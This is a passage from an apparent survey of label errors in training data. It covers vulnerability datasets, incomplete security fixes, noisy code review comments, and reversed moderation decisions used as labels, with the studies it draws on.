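In Chen's Big-Vul sample, 15.6% of the functions failed only because of the extra condition, since their flaw was spread out. Counting those as correct would raise the score from 25% to 41%, close to the 39% that Risse's team found. The same adjustment for DiverseVul gives 70%, against Risse's 65%.

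The gap for Devign is larger and has two main causes. Risse's team rejected 27 of 100 labels because the commit had not fixed a security flaw, whereas Croft's team rejected 5 of 70 for that reason. Risse's team rejected another 19 because the function had changed only to accommodate the repair, compared with 3 of 70 for Croft's. Risse's team suggests that Croft's figure was higher because it included functions labelled safe, but Croft's team says it examined only functions labelled vulnerable.

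Risse's results also show how often the rule about changed functions mislabels code when the commit really was a security fix. In Big-Vul, 87 of the 100 functions came from security fixes, and 39 of those (45%) were actually vulnerable. The share was 67% in Devign and 66% in DiverseVul. So even when a builder correctly identifies a security fix, between a third and just over half of the functions labelled vulnerable in these datasets are not.

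Zhang and Chen checked far more functions by running them. They covered all 35,849 functions that Big-Vul, DiverseVul and a third dataset, PrimeVul, label as vulnerable. They had AI agents rebuild old versions of the programs and try to trigger a fault in each function. An agent could reject a label only if it triggered no fault, showed that the disputed code had run under a suitable attack, and explained why the function was not to blame.

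In Big-Vul, the agents confirmed 40% of the labels, rejected 43% and left the rest undecided. In DiverseVul, they confirmed 56% and rejected 11%. Two members of the researchers' own team reviewed 581 of these decisions without knowing the agents' verdicts, and agreed with at least 90% of them in every group. But the agents confirmed a label if the function contained any real defect, even if it wasn't the one in the CVE record. This led to many of their disagreements with Risse's team about Big-Vul.

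The agents confirmed 92% of the labels in PrimeVul, which kept a function only if it was the only one its commit changed or if the CVE description named it. This stricter rule avoids most tangling but discards many real vulnerabilities. *The Repeat Offenders* (2025), a study of bug-prone code, reports the same trade-off when it counts only fixes that change a single function. A dataset built this way probably also over-represents flaws that are easy to fix in one place.

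### Faults that no single function contains

Some flaws cannot be assigned to one function even in principle. Loose and colleagues mention one in Heimdal, a program for logging in to computer networks. The programmer corrected a faulty check in one function, but the crash the check should have prevented happened in another, which the commit did not change. The usual rule labels the first function vulnerable and the second, if the dataset includes it, safe. Risse and colleagues cite earlier research in which the repair and the failure were in different functions for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied.

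Their own results suggest a more general problem. They confirmed that 151 functions in their three samples were faulty, but found that an expert could not have known this about any of them from the function alone. For instance, one function in the machine-learning software TensorFlow divides by a number that another part of the program supplies. It crashes if the number is zero, but a reader can't tell from the function whether that ever happens, because every caller might check the number first.

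The same is true of functions labelled safe. Risse and colleagues could imagine a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable for 82 of the 90 they examined. A "vulnerable" or "safe" label therefore describes how a function behaves in a particular program, and a model given only the function lacks the evidence to tell which label applies.

Models can still score well by using other clues. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on Big-Vul, compared with 0.96 for the best published model. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48, so word counts do not explain every good result.

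### Whether the extra code does harm

A builder might reply that the surplus labels are harmless context. A security expert investigating `copy_name` would want to read the functions that call it, so a model that flags `print_label` is at least pointing to related code. Filters can also help, since Herbold and colleagues found that simple rules for recognising test files, comments and spacing deal with most tangling.

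The filters do not help with a caller whose code really changed, and models learn from such mislabelled functions. Croft and colleagues tested models on the functions they had checked by hand, after excluding those functions from training. All of these functions had originally been labelled "vulnerable", so every function a model flagged counted as correct under the old labels. Under the corrected labels, about 50% of the flagged functions in Big-Vul and 71% of those in Devign were vulnerable. Flagging functions at random would have given about 54% and 80%. The models had learned to flag mislabelled functions at least as readily as vulnerable ones.

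Zhang and Chen got more mixed results with five models. When they regraded the models against corrected labels, every F1 score fell on both Big-Vul and DiverseVul. For one model, LineVul, the share of flagged Big-Vul functions that were actually vulnerable fell from 91% to 47%, but its AUC only fell from 0.965 to 0.960. The model still ranked faulty functions above most ordinary code, but it also flagged many functions that programmers had changed alongside the faulty ones.

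Zhang and Chen then removed the functions with rejected labels from the test, leaving only confirmed faulty functions and ones that had always been labeled safe in the dataset. On Big-Vul, four of the five models did better when trained on the original labels, but on DiverseVul, four of the five did better with corrected labels. They trained each model only once per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

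The defence is therefore strongest for a tool that directs an expert to a suspicious region of code. It is much weaker for a tool that has to name the faulty function, and weaker still for a model that learns to write repairs. If the model imitates the shop's whole commit, it learns to move `format_date` and tidy `log_order` as part of fixing a memory flaw. If its reward depends on similarity to the historical patch, it gets a lower reward for repairing only `copy_name`.

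## Fixes that do not fully fix

An incomplete fix is an attempted fix that leaves part or all of the fault in place. This can happen even when the programmer changes the right lines. For example, the new `get_invoice` is still faulty if the database library ignores an empty `owner`. Other fixes remove the fault but introduce a new one. Either way, the dataset contains faulty code labelled "safe".

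### Records with more than one patch

A failed fix becomes visible when someone has to fix the same problem again. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) looked for such cases among the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) published up to May 2025. They found 25,113 CVE records with a patch in open-source code, of which 1,646 (6.6%) linked to more than one commit. Three security researchers read all 1,646 and sorted them by the reason for the extra commits. A record can belong to several categories. A branch is a parallel version of a project, such as an older release that still gets fixes.

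| Why the record has several commits | CVEs | The code after the first commit |
|---|---|---|
| Same flaw in other branches or projects | 830 | Fixed there, still vulnerable elsewhere |
| Same flaw in several places in one branch | 30 | Fixed in one place only |
| Temporary workaround, then a proper fix | 16 | Harder to attack, but still flawed |
| Fix plus documentation, tests or similar | 128 | Fixed, if the fix came first |
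| Incomplete fix | 641 | Still vulnerable |
| Fix that introduced a bug | 119 | Faulty in a new way |

Incomplete fixes therefore appear in 2.6% of the 25,113 CVEs, and fixes that introduced a bug in 0.5%.

One of the 119 involves the names of network devices in Linux. A programmer added a call to a function that checks whether a name is valid. The function returns a negative number for a bad name and zero or more for a good one, but the programmer treated every result except zero as a failure. The kernel then rejected most valid names until a second patch changed the condition. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch created a new vulnerability, its author was almost always already a highly experienced contributor, typically a founder, core developer or early collaborator.

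Another 127 records link to both the commit that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it, because the NVD has no separate tag for commits that introduce flaws. Anyone who treats every linked commit as a fix will label the sound code from before the flaw "vulnerable" and the flawed code that replaced it "safe".

### A limit that negative numbers pass

Qi and colleagues illustrate incomplete fixes with CVE-2012-0038, a flaw in the Linux file system XFS. XFS can store a list of who may use a file, and the kernel reads the number of entries in that list from the disk into a variable called `count`. According to NVD's *CVE-2012-0038*, a malformed list could make the kernel write past the end of a block of memory and crash. The first patch added a limit:

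```
+if (count > XFS_ACL_MAX_ENTRIES)
+    return ERR_PTR(-EFSCORRUPTED);
```

But `count` was a signed integer, a type that can hold negative numbers. When the kernel stores a very large number from the disk in a variable of this type, the result can be negative, and a negative number is never above the limit. Wang, in *xfs*, explained that `count` "can go negative and bypass the check", and changed one line so that it could no longer be negative:

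```
-int count, i;
+unsigned int count, i;
```

This second patch came 18 days after the first. The function now has three versions, and their labels depend on when a builder reads the log and how they treat the two commits.

| Version of the function | Actual state | Log read between the patches | Log read later, each commit labelled separately | Log read later, both commits treated as one fix |
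|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| With the limit | Vulnerable | Safe | Both safe and vulnerable | Vulnerable, or left out |
| With the limit and an unsigned counter | Safe | Does not exist yet | Safe | Safe |

Only the last method gets every label right. It requires the builder to know that the two commits belong together, which is easy in this case. By January 2012, Whitcroft (2012) in *xfs* had filed the second patch for older versions of Ubuntu as part two of two under the same CVE number. If nobody had linked the patches, a builder who followed the CVE record to the first patch alone would get the labels in the third column, no matter how much later they did it.

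A model trained on those labels learns that a limit on `count` makes the function safe, whatever type of number `count` is. Labelling each commit separately gives the middle version two contradictory labels. Many builders discard contradictory examples, which here would remove the one version that shows why the first patch failed. That patch can still be used in a preference pair, since the function is better with the limit than without it.

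The apparent location of the flaw also depends on which of the two commits is used. The first commit only adds lines, so it marks no line of the old code as faulty. The second marks the declaration of `count`, which the first programmer had left unchanged.

### How programmers miss part of a fault

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces 26 failed fixes in the Linux kernel to three causes. The researchers found the fixes by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect". The first patch repaired only some of the defects in 11 cases, and in the other 15 it repaired them wrongly or introduced new ones.

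Some programmers removed a bug's symptom without fixing its cause. One deleted an assertion, a check that halts the program when something supposedly impossible happens. The kernel could then release the same block of memory twice, and a programmer had to write a second patch that took a different approach.

In other cases, developers understood the flaw but overlooked similar code. One patch fixed several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Another fixed the main development version of the kernel but never reached one Ubuntu release.

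The third group understood the flaw but made a mistake in the repair. One programmer put a new check after a point where the program could leave the loop, so the check did not always run. Another meant to clear two neighbouring variables with almost identical names, but cleared the first one twice and missed the second.

Which code gets the wrong label depends on the cause. When a programmer treats the symptom or botches the repair, the corrected function is wrongly labelled "safe". In the tmpfs case, the repaired file systems are correctly labelled "safe", but tmpfs is mislabelled because the commit did not change it and a builder would therefore assume it was sound. Checking the corrected functions more carefully would not reveal that error.

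### Why 2.6% is a floor

Qi and colleagues could count a failed fix only if somebody had added the follow-up to the same CVE record. Many follow-ups get their own CVE number instead. *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025) searched CVE descriptions for the phrase "incomplete fix for CVE" and found 488 pairs of failed and follow-up patches. The new record does not always mention the old one. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) describes a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in February 2026. Microsoft closed a gap in that patch in April under a new CVE number, and the April advisory does not mention the earlier CVE.

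Some follow-up fixes get no CVE number. Liu and colleagues found that a security fix for digital television drivers in the Linux kernel had missed several drivers, which the maintainers later corrected in an ordinary bug fix. Maintainers also do not always see the CVE catalogue as their job. When a user pointed out that a CVE record for the text editor Vim linked to the wrong commit, the developer replied, "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping."

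Woo and colleagues searched the later history of 8,100 security patches for follow-ups that the records omit. They looked for commits that changed the same function near the same lines and either deleted a line the patch had added or restored a line it had deleted. After checking the results by hand, they found that 476 patches (5.9%) had needed at least one such follow-up, not counting the pairs already known. For 239 of them (3.0% of all the patches), the follow-up served a security purpose. The other follow-ups mostly tidied the code or repaired compilation errors. Public databases disclosed only about one in eight of the security follow-ups.

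These figures have errors in both directions. Woo and colleagues judged whether a commit was a security fix largely by words such as "fix" and "bug" in its message, which also appear in messages about other changes. Their search also misses any follow-up that doesn't change the first patch's lines again, which was 28% of follow-ups in a trial on 236 known pairs. It would miss the second XFS patch, which changed only the declaration.

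Liu and colleagues cite a higher figure from earlier research, that 12% of all security fixes are incomplete. That research gives two estimates, about 7% for incomplete fixes and about 5% for fixes that introduced new errors. Adding them suits Liu and colleagues' definition, which covers both kinds of failure, but counts some fixes twice. The estimates rest on a sample of 50 CVEs, of which 26 had an incomplete fix and 17 had a fix that introduced an error, including 4 that had both. Counting each CVE once gives 39 of the 50, or about 11% of all security fixes. For incomplete fixes in the narrower sense, the right figure is 7%, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from 5% to 9%.

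The same research shows that CVE records omit many follow-up commits. In the NVD data, 11.5% of about 3,100 CVEs had several commits in one repository. When the researchers also searched each repository for later commits that mentioned the CVE number or the first patch, the share rose to 22.0%. They then excluded CVEs whose commits all fell within 24 hours, because programmers had probably split one repair across several commits. About 65% of the incomplete fixes that Qi and colleagues could date were also completed within a day. Excluding those would cut their share from 2.6% to about 0.9%, so searching the repositories found several times as many slow repairs as reading the CVE records did. The two studies cover different CVEs and years, which may explain part of the difference.

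Counts of incomplete fixes leave out the gaps that nobody has found. Markovic reports a study by Oren Yomtov of the company Terra Security, who looked for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass. Fixes for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited were described this way about four times as often as fixes for other flaws from the same vendors. Yomtov thinks this is probably because more people study those patches. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that someone later reported as broken also rose about eightfold in 2026. A rise that steep is probably due more to closer scrutiny than to worse programming, though the reports alone are not enough to confirm this.

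If attention does explain the pattern, the remaining errors are systematic, with more corrected labels for famous flaws and more false "safe" labels for obscure ones. Incomplete fixes still account for far fewer wrong labels than tangled changes do, because the highest estimate here is about one fix in nine.

### When the log is read

A false "safe" label lasts at least until someone notices what the fix missed. Liu and colleagues report that most of the kernel's failed fixes took between 50 and 200 days to correct. The longest delay was 1,564 days (more than four years), for the variable that the programmer had forgotten to clear. Woo and colleagues measured a median delay of 64 days and a mean of 168.

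Both are much longer than the delays in the CVE records that Qi and colleagues read, where most incomplete fixes were completed within a day. The way each team found its cases probably explains the difference. Each of the 26 kernel cases covers two CVEs, and a gap that a programmer closes the same day seldom gets its own CVE number. But if a dataset builder labels each commit separately, the version between the two patches still enters the dataset as "safe", even if it existed for only an hour.

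Advisories also change over time. On 11 December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used library for building websites, published one about a flaw that could make a server hang. React (2025) stated that the original fix was incomplete and had left versions 19.0.2, 19.1.3 and 19.2.2 vulnerable, but that versions 19.0.3, 19.1.4 and 19.2.3 were safe. On 26 January 2026, after researchers had found further cases, the developers revised the page to say that the fixes in 19.0.3, 19.1.4 and 19.2.3 were also incomplete and that 19.0.4, 19.1.5 and 19.2.4 were safe.

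For 46 days, a builder who consulted the official source would have labelled version 19.2.3 "safe". The updated page gives the opposite label and no longer shows the December statement, so two datasets built from the same advisory can contradict each other even though neither builder made a mistake. The January label is now out of date too. Corgea's *Facebook React has a Denial of Service Vulnerability in React Server Components* lists a further flaw of the same general type that affects every version up to 19.0.5, 19.1.6 and 19.2.5. This may be a separate flaw rather than another gap in the old fix, but either way, a dataset that calls 19.2.4 "safe" without naming a particular flaw is wrong.

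React's developers regard such follow-ups as normal, because researchers examine the surrounding code after any critical disclosure. The developers also gave each round of fixes its own CVE number, so a builder who looks only for several patches under one number could miss the sequence.

One precaution is to leave out recent fixes. Woo and colleagues found that 68.6% of follow-ups arrived within 100 days, so a builder who waits that long before including a fix gives about two thirds of them time to appear. Waiting helps only if the builder then looks for follow-ups, both in the repository's later commits and in the CVE record. The builder should also record the date they read the log, so that others can tell which labels to check again.

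Programmers who copy open-source code face the same problem. Woo and colleagues found 302 pieces of incompletely patched code in the latest versions of 95 popular projects, even though some of the follow-up fixes had been available for years.

### Whether a model can recognise a failed fix

A builder would not need to wait if a model could recognise an insufficient patch as soon as it appeared. Qi and colleagues tested whether seven vulnerability detectors could do this. They trained the detectors in the usual way, on CVEs with a single patch, then gave them functions from the incomplete fixes. Of these functions, 738 came from just before the final patch and were still vulnerable, and 556 came from just after it.

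The detectors were right between 43% and 49% of the time. Answering "safe" for every function in this test would score 43%, and five of the seven detectors came close to doing that. They recognised between 0.3% and 14% of the functions that were still vulnerable. CodeBERT, for example, found 10%, compared with 39% of the vulnerable functions in an ordinary test. The training data encouraged this bias towards "safe" because it contained 29 safe functions for every vulnerable one.

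The other two detectors erred in the opposite direction, and neither could distinguish half-repaired functions from repaired ones. Devign, a model published with the dataset of the same name, flagged 63% of the functions that were still vulnerable and 66% of those that programmers had finished repairing. ReVeal flagged 50% and 52%.

Qi and colleagues found that the models often gave the same answer for a function before the first patch, between the patches and after the last one. The versions are very similar, and in the XFS case the last two differ by a single word. The test does not show how well current general-purpose models would do, because the researchers excluded large language models, which might have seen the CVE records during training.

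They also tested two tools that search for copies of known vulnerable code. Each tool received the first patch for a flaw and had to find other places that needed the same repair. FIRE found 52% of them, compared with 90% in its developers' own tests on ordinary copies. The older ReDebug found 17%, compared with 38%. The vulnerable code often differed too much between branches for the tools to match it. Running the project's tests can also catch an incomplete fix, but only if someone wrote a test for the part it missed.

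Liu and colleagues had some success with a narrower search. They used a program to find kernel patches that made the same edit in many similar places, then checked by hand whether the programmers had missed any places. Among the patches for 1,615 CVEs, they found two incomplete fixes. One was the patch for the television drivers. The other was a June 2017 repair to the kernel's memory code for a dozen types of processor. It covered every type the kernel supported at the time, but became incomplete in 2018, when developers added support for another type, NDS32, by reusing existing code without the repair.

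## Code review comments and edits as labels

With security fixes, dataset builders have to guess what was wrong and which lines mattered. In code review, a reviewer attaches a written objection to a particular line, and the code's author responds in the next version. But much of what reviewers write makes sense only to a colleague who knows the project.

### Two training pairs from one thread

Suppose the online shop's programmer submits the new `get_invoice` for review. The reviewer asks whether `owner` can be empty, and the programmer replies that it can, for visitors who have not logged in. The reviewer writes "Reuse the check from the basket page", and the programmer adds that check and resubmits the code.

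Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, examined models for writing review comments and for revising code in response to them. The shop's thread could yield examples for both tasks:

| Task | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Write the comment | The diff | "Can `owner` be empty?" |
| Write the comment | The diff | "Reuse the check from the basket page" |
| Revise the code | The diff and the comment about the basket page | `get_invoice` with the added check |

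The reviewer's question about `owner` isn't a request for a change. Nobody could predict the comment about the basket page from the diff alone, because it depends on the programmer's reply and on code in another file. Without that file, a model asked to revise the code has to invent the check.

The models that Tufano and colleagues examined receive very little context. Two take a single Java function as input, and the third, CodeReviewer, takes one changed stretch of a file. Their data include comments such as "ah, ok, that would be clearer", which means nothing without the earlier messages. The models also did badly at tasks that need more context, such as moving code between components or deciding which other parts of a program should be able to call a function.

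### How many comments are unsuitable

Centellas-Claros and colleagues drew 383 training pairs at random from the CodeReviewer dataset. Two researchers independently judged whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. Their Cohen's κ was 0.758, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Because suitable and unsuitable pairs were almost equally common, this implies that they agreed on about 88% of pairs. After discussing the rest, they judged 184 pairs (48%) unsuitable.

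| Problem with the comment | Pairs | Share of sample | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of actionability | 98 | 25.6% | A question that suggests no change (56) |
| Dependence on missing context | 61 | 15.9% | A possibly useful point that nobody could infer from the diff (44) |
| Ambiguity | 25 | 6.5% | An unclear or incomplete request (20) |

Two earlier audits found lower shares. Tufano and colleagues discarded 574 of 2,291 examples (25%) from the test data for three models across both tasks, including 132 of the 412 comments from CodeReviewer (32%). Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, judged 98 of 270 CodeReviewer training comments (36%) to be noisy. Centellas-Claros and colleagues cite the two audits as finding 38% and 25%, but those figures don't match the original papers.

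The audits asked different questions:

| Audit | Unsuitable | What a suitable example had to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | 25% | A person given the input can understand the reason for the output |
| Liu and colleagues | 36% | The comment clearly asks for an improvement to the code |
| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | 48% | The comment is actionable, and a model could be expected to write it from the diff |

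Understanding a written comment is much easier than thinking of it from the diff. "Reuse the check from the basket page" would probably pass Liu's test, because it clearly requests a change, but would fail the test used by Centellas-Claros and colleagues. Excluding the 61 pairs that depended on missing context lowers their share of unsuitable pairs to 32%, within the range of the earlier audits.

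Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two audits of training comments. Allowing for it, Liu's figure would range from about 31% to 42% and the later one from about 43% to 53%. The 25% is harder to compare because Tufano and colleagues examined only Java code and deliberately included many examples that the models had answered correctly.

### Conversation as training data

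Centellas-Claros and colleagues object to calling all these comments noise. Reviewers ask questions to understand a change and acknowledge replies to keep the conversation going, so these comments are useful in the review. But dataset builders use them as reference answers for the different task of requesting a change from the diff alone. Training on them rewards text that sounds like a review, whether or not it gives the author anything to act on.

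The objection is strongest for comments that depend on missing context. Someone building a tool that requests changes loses little by deleting "Why do we have this flag?" Deleting every comment that refers to another file would remove useful criticism and probably leave the dataset with too few examples of faults that involve several parts of a program. Centellas-Claros and colleagues recommend giving the model more of what the reviewer had, such as earlier messages, related code, project conventions and automated test results.

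They also want models to be able to abstain or ask for more information. Filtering can't teach this, because every pair in the dataset has a comment as its answer, so even after filtering there is no example of a change that needs no comment.

### Filtering out bad comments

To test filtering, Liu and colleagues asked language models to classify comments as valid or noisy and compared the answers with their own labels for the 270 comments. Of the comments that GPT-3.5 called valid, 85% were valid, compared with 64% in the whole sample. But it recognised only 63 of the 172 valid comments, so filtering with it would have discarded nearly two thirds of them.

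GPT-3.5 did better when given only the comment. Adding the diff lowered the share of valid comments among those it kept to 76%. The filter therefore selected mainly for comments worded like requests, and it could not determine whether a request suited the code.

The researchers nevertheless applied this filter to the full dataset and trained the CodeReviewer model on what remained. They scored the model's comments with BLEU, which measures the overlap in words and short phrases between a model's comment and the human one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

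| Training data | Pairs | BLEU on all test comments | BLEU on test comments judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 |
| Random selection of the same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 |

The score on valid comments rose by 13%, and the random selection shows that the dataset's smaller size did not cause the gain. All the scores are low, partly because two people can make the same point in different words, so the researchers also rated comments on 100 code changes by hand. The average informativeness score rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and the average relevance score from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3.

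In one example, a human reviewer asked the author to change the style of a variable name. The model trained on the original data wrote, "What is the purpose of this line?" The model trained on the filtered data wrote, "Please rename `$prev_ref` to `$previousRef`."

The experiment shows that filtering produces more specific comments, but the ratings did not cover whether the comments were correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even the human comments they called valid could be technically wrong, and that generated comments might refer to code that does not exist.

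Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried to improve the filter by describing their categories of unsuitable comments to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but this made little difference. On their own 383 pairs, the best filter reached an F1 score of 0.65 for recognising suitable comments, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. Both models are old, and newer ones may judge comments better. But when a comment depends on missing context, the remedy is to supply that context, and even a perfect filter could only remove the comment.

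### Rewriting comments with a language model

A builder can ask a language model to reword an unclear comment instead of deleting it. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, did this with 176,613 comments from the CodeReviewer data. Llama 3.1 70B rated every comment, and the researchers removed the 5,895 it had scored as least relevant. They then had the model reword the rest to be clear, concise and civil, and instructed it to preserve their meaning.

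They trained one copy of a code model on the original comments and another on the rewritten versions. BLEU rose from 7.71 to 11.26, but they graded each copy against its own version of the comments, and the rewritten ones were easier to match because they were so alike. A later paper, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026), reports that the word "consider" appears 142,181 times in the 170,718 rewritten comments, so a model can raise its score on such data just by starting every comment with "Consider".

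Their test of code revision is more convincing. They gave a model either the original comment or the rewritten one and compared its code with the human author's revision, which was the same in both cases. The similarity score was 22% higher with the rewritten comments, evidently because their instructions were clearer.

However, the rewrites did not always preserve the meaning. The share of comments that Llama classified as giving specific instructions or recommendations rose from 62.6% to 90.2%, which suggests that it had turned many questions and observations into instructions. It also added reasons that the reviewers had not given. For example, one reviewer had suggested making a variable private, and the rewritten comment recommended this "for consistency and encapsulation".

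In another case, a reviewer complained about a system of identifiers and asked whether an invalid identifier should be −1 or 0. The 2025 rewrite was an instruction to return 0. The 2026 method produced a suggestion to replace both numbers with a more explicit value or an exception (an error signal that interrupts the program). The reviewer had requested neither change.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are using a language model, to check whether rewriting changed the comments' meaning. The rewritten comments scored 0.84 on average with the 2025 method and 0.90 with the 2026 method, where identical texts score 1. But a high average doesn't rule out serious mistakes, since "return 0" and "return −1" are similar texts with opposite effects.

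The 2026 method limits the problem by rewriting only the 77,824 comments that Llama rated as uncivil, unclear or wordy. The other 92,894 are still in the reviewers' own words. A rewritten comment is still a human correction if only its wording has changed. If the model chose the fix, the human contributed only the topic, and the builder should label the request as machine-written.

Keeping the original alongside the rewrite would let others check what changed. The code author's next version might also show what the reviewer's question led to. But Tufano and colleagues could not find those revisions in CodeReviewer's comment-writing data, which paired each comment only with the code that prompted it.

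### Accept, reject and ignore

AI tools now write review comments too, and developers' responses to them form another correction log. In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one such log from a global internet company. They wanted to train a filter that would block bad comments before developers had to read them. Developers could accept a comment, reject it as wrong or worthless, or take no action, which the log recorded as "ignore". Those who took no action had often collapsed the comment first.

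An ignored comment may be wrong, but it may also be correct but unimportant, or the developer may never have read it. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that developers with tight deadlines ignore most comments, including some they should accept. Treating "ignore" as "reject" would therefore teach the filter to block comments that developers had no time for.

A rejected comment may also be correct. The company's definition of a low-quality comment included correct suggestions that were not worth the effort of carrying out. A developer who rejects a large refactoring the day before a release may agree that it would improve the code.

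Three senior engineers judged each comment in a small set, and the majority decided its label. There were 100 labels at first and later 1,000, far too few to replace the 74,876 recorded responses, so the researchers trained six models on the responses and used the engineers' labels to choose the best combination, which then relabelled the whole log. The table gives the results for two ways of combining the models' outputs, using 100 expert labels.

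| Developer's response | Relabelled good unless every chosen model called it bad | Relabelled good by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 96% | 94% |
| Ignore | 84% | 76% |
| Reject | 70% | 56% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that silence often means a comment was tacitly accepted, or was correct but trivial. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because five of the six models were trained on data that labelled some ignored comments as good. The researchers also chose the combination with the highest ratio of bad to good comments blocked, which favoured cautious models. Both decisions made the label "good" more likely. The engineers did not review the log, so the 70% is not their estimate of how many rejections were mistaken.

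A separate test on 1,000 comments labelled by engineers gives firmer evidence about the filter. When trained on the raw responses, it blocked 73% of the bad comments but also 35% of the good ones. When trained on data relabelled using 1,000 expert labels and unanimous verdicts, it blocked 48% of the bad comments and 13% of the good ones. Blocking less suits a company that worries about losing useful warnings, but the new filter is not clearly better at telling good comments from bad, because making the old one block less readily might have had a similar effect.

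### Complying without agreeing

An "accept" can be misleading too. Yu and colleagues warn that language models often sound authoritative, so junior developers may accept bad suggestions without checking them. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

When a programmer needs a human reviewer's approval, the reviewer can get a change made without persuading the programmer that it is right. Suppose a reviewer wants `invoice` renamed to `customer_invoice`. The programmer prefers the shorter name but makes the change because arguing would delay the release. The log then contains the same comment and edit as if the reviewer had convinced them.

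Datasets of "useful" comments are prone to this problem. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2025) describes several definitions of usefulness. An influential study at Microsoft counted a comment as useful if it led to a code change, and found that more than a third were not useful. A dataset from Google's Chromium browser project labeled 2,994 comments as useful because code authors had clicked "Done" on them. For OpenDev, an open-source community, researchers looked for signs that the code author appreciated or acknowledged the comment. A code author can do any of these things out of politeness or to finish the review.

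The definition of usefulness may affect what researchers conclude about experience. According to Ahmed and Eisty, two studies found that developers' experience was associated with more useful comments, while the OpenDev study found the opposite. The first two studies both counted a comment as useful if it led to a change. Experienced reviewers may write better comments, but code authors may also be more willing to defer to them. The projects also differed in other ways, so the disagreement does not establish that deference was responsible.

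There is some evidence that status matters in reviews. Ahmed and Eisty cite a study at Google in which tone and power contributed to breakdowns between authors and reviewers. This makes reluctant compliance plausible, but it does not show how many edits result from it. The research on deadlines does not show this either, because it concerns comments that developers ignored.

Why code authors follow senior reviewers matters for training methods that give those reviewers' comments more weight. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) uses reviewers' past experience of writing and reviewing code as a signal of comment quality. This should improve the training data if code authors follow experienced reviewers because their advice is good. But if they comply because of the reviewers' position, a high compliance rate is not evidence that the signal works.

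Authors also revise code without doing what the reviewer asked. Tufano and colleagues inspected 964 code-revision examples and found 74 (8%) in which the author had changed something else and left the comment unaddressed. Training on these examples penalises a model for carrying out the request correctly. Even when the author did comply, it is safest to treat a preference pair that favours the revised code as the reviewer's preference, because the log does not show whether the author agreed.

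## Reversed moderation decisions as labels

Reversed moderation decisions are an imperfect record of mistakes, because platforms restore posts for many reasons and rarely reconsider a removal unless somebody contests it. A reversal looks like much stronger evidence of a mistake than a code revision does, since the platform has overruled its own decision, while a programmer may revise code to satisfy a reviewer without agreeing.

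### From removal to reinstatement

Suppose a woman films an attack in the street and posts the video with a caption condemning the attack, but software removes it for glorifying violence. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms in Europe and found that software had enforced the vast majority.

The woman appeals. A human reviewer watches the video, reads the caption and restores the post. If the reviewer had rejected her appeal, she could have gone to an out-of-court dispute body under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). That body's decision would not have bound the platform.

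A dataset builder can use the restored video to label the removal as wrong and the video as allowed. Both labels are correct here, but either or both can be wrong when the platform reverses a removal for a different reason.

| Reason for the reversal | Was the removal wrong, given the rules and evidence at the time? | Does the post comply with the rules now? |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread the caption | Yes | Yes |
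| The user supplies new evidence, such as proof that she is a reporter | No | Yes, given that evidence |
| The platform has relaxed the rule | No | Yes |
| The platform restores the post as a goodwill gesture | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Appeal reviewers restore anything doubtful | Unclear | Unclear |
| The platform sends the dispute body no file and loses by default | Unknown | Unknown |

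A moderation log may not record why a decision was reversed. In their paper on moderation records, Agarwal and colleagues warn about tables that mix posts restored on appeal with posts restored in bulk, because the law required it, or because a faulty classifier had removed them.

Reddit's volunteer moderators often reverse a ban without thinking it was a mistake. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, interviewed moderators about how they handle appeals from banned users. The moderators considered how users behaved elsewhere on Reddit and whether they understood the rules, and were more likely to readmit those who apologised. Some appeals revealed mistakes, for instance when a moderator "simply did not get the joke". But if a user admits the offence, apologises and is readmitted, the ban was probably justified, and a model trained to treat every successful appeal as a wrongful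 ban would learn that it wasn't.

Rule changes cause a different problem. In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would lift restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. Suppose the company had removed a post under the old rules in December 2024 and restored it under the new ones in February. Each decision would be correct under the rules in force at the time, and a builder who labelled the removal "wrong" would be judging it by later rules. If nobody had appealed, the post would still be labelled a violation, while an identical one from February would be labelled acceptable. Builders can avoid such contradictions by storing the version of the rules with each record.

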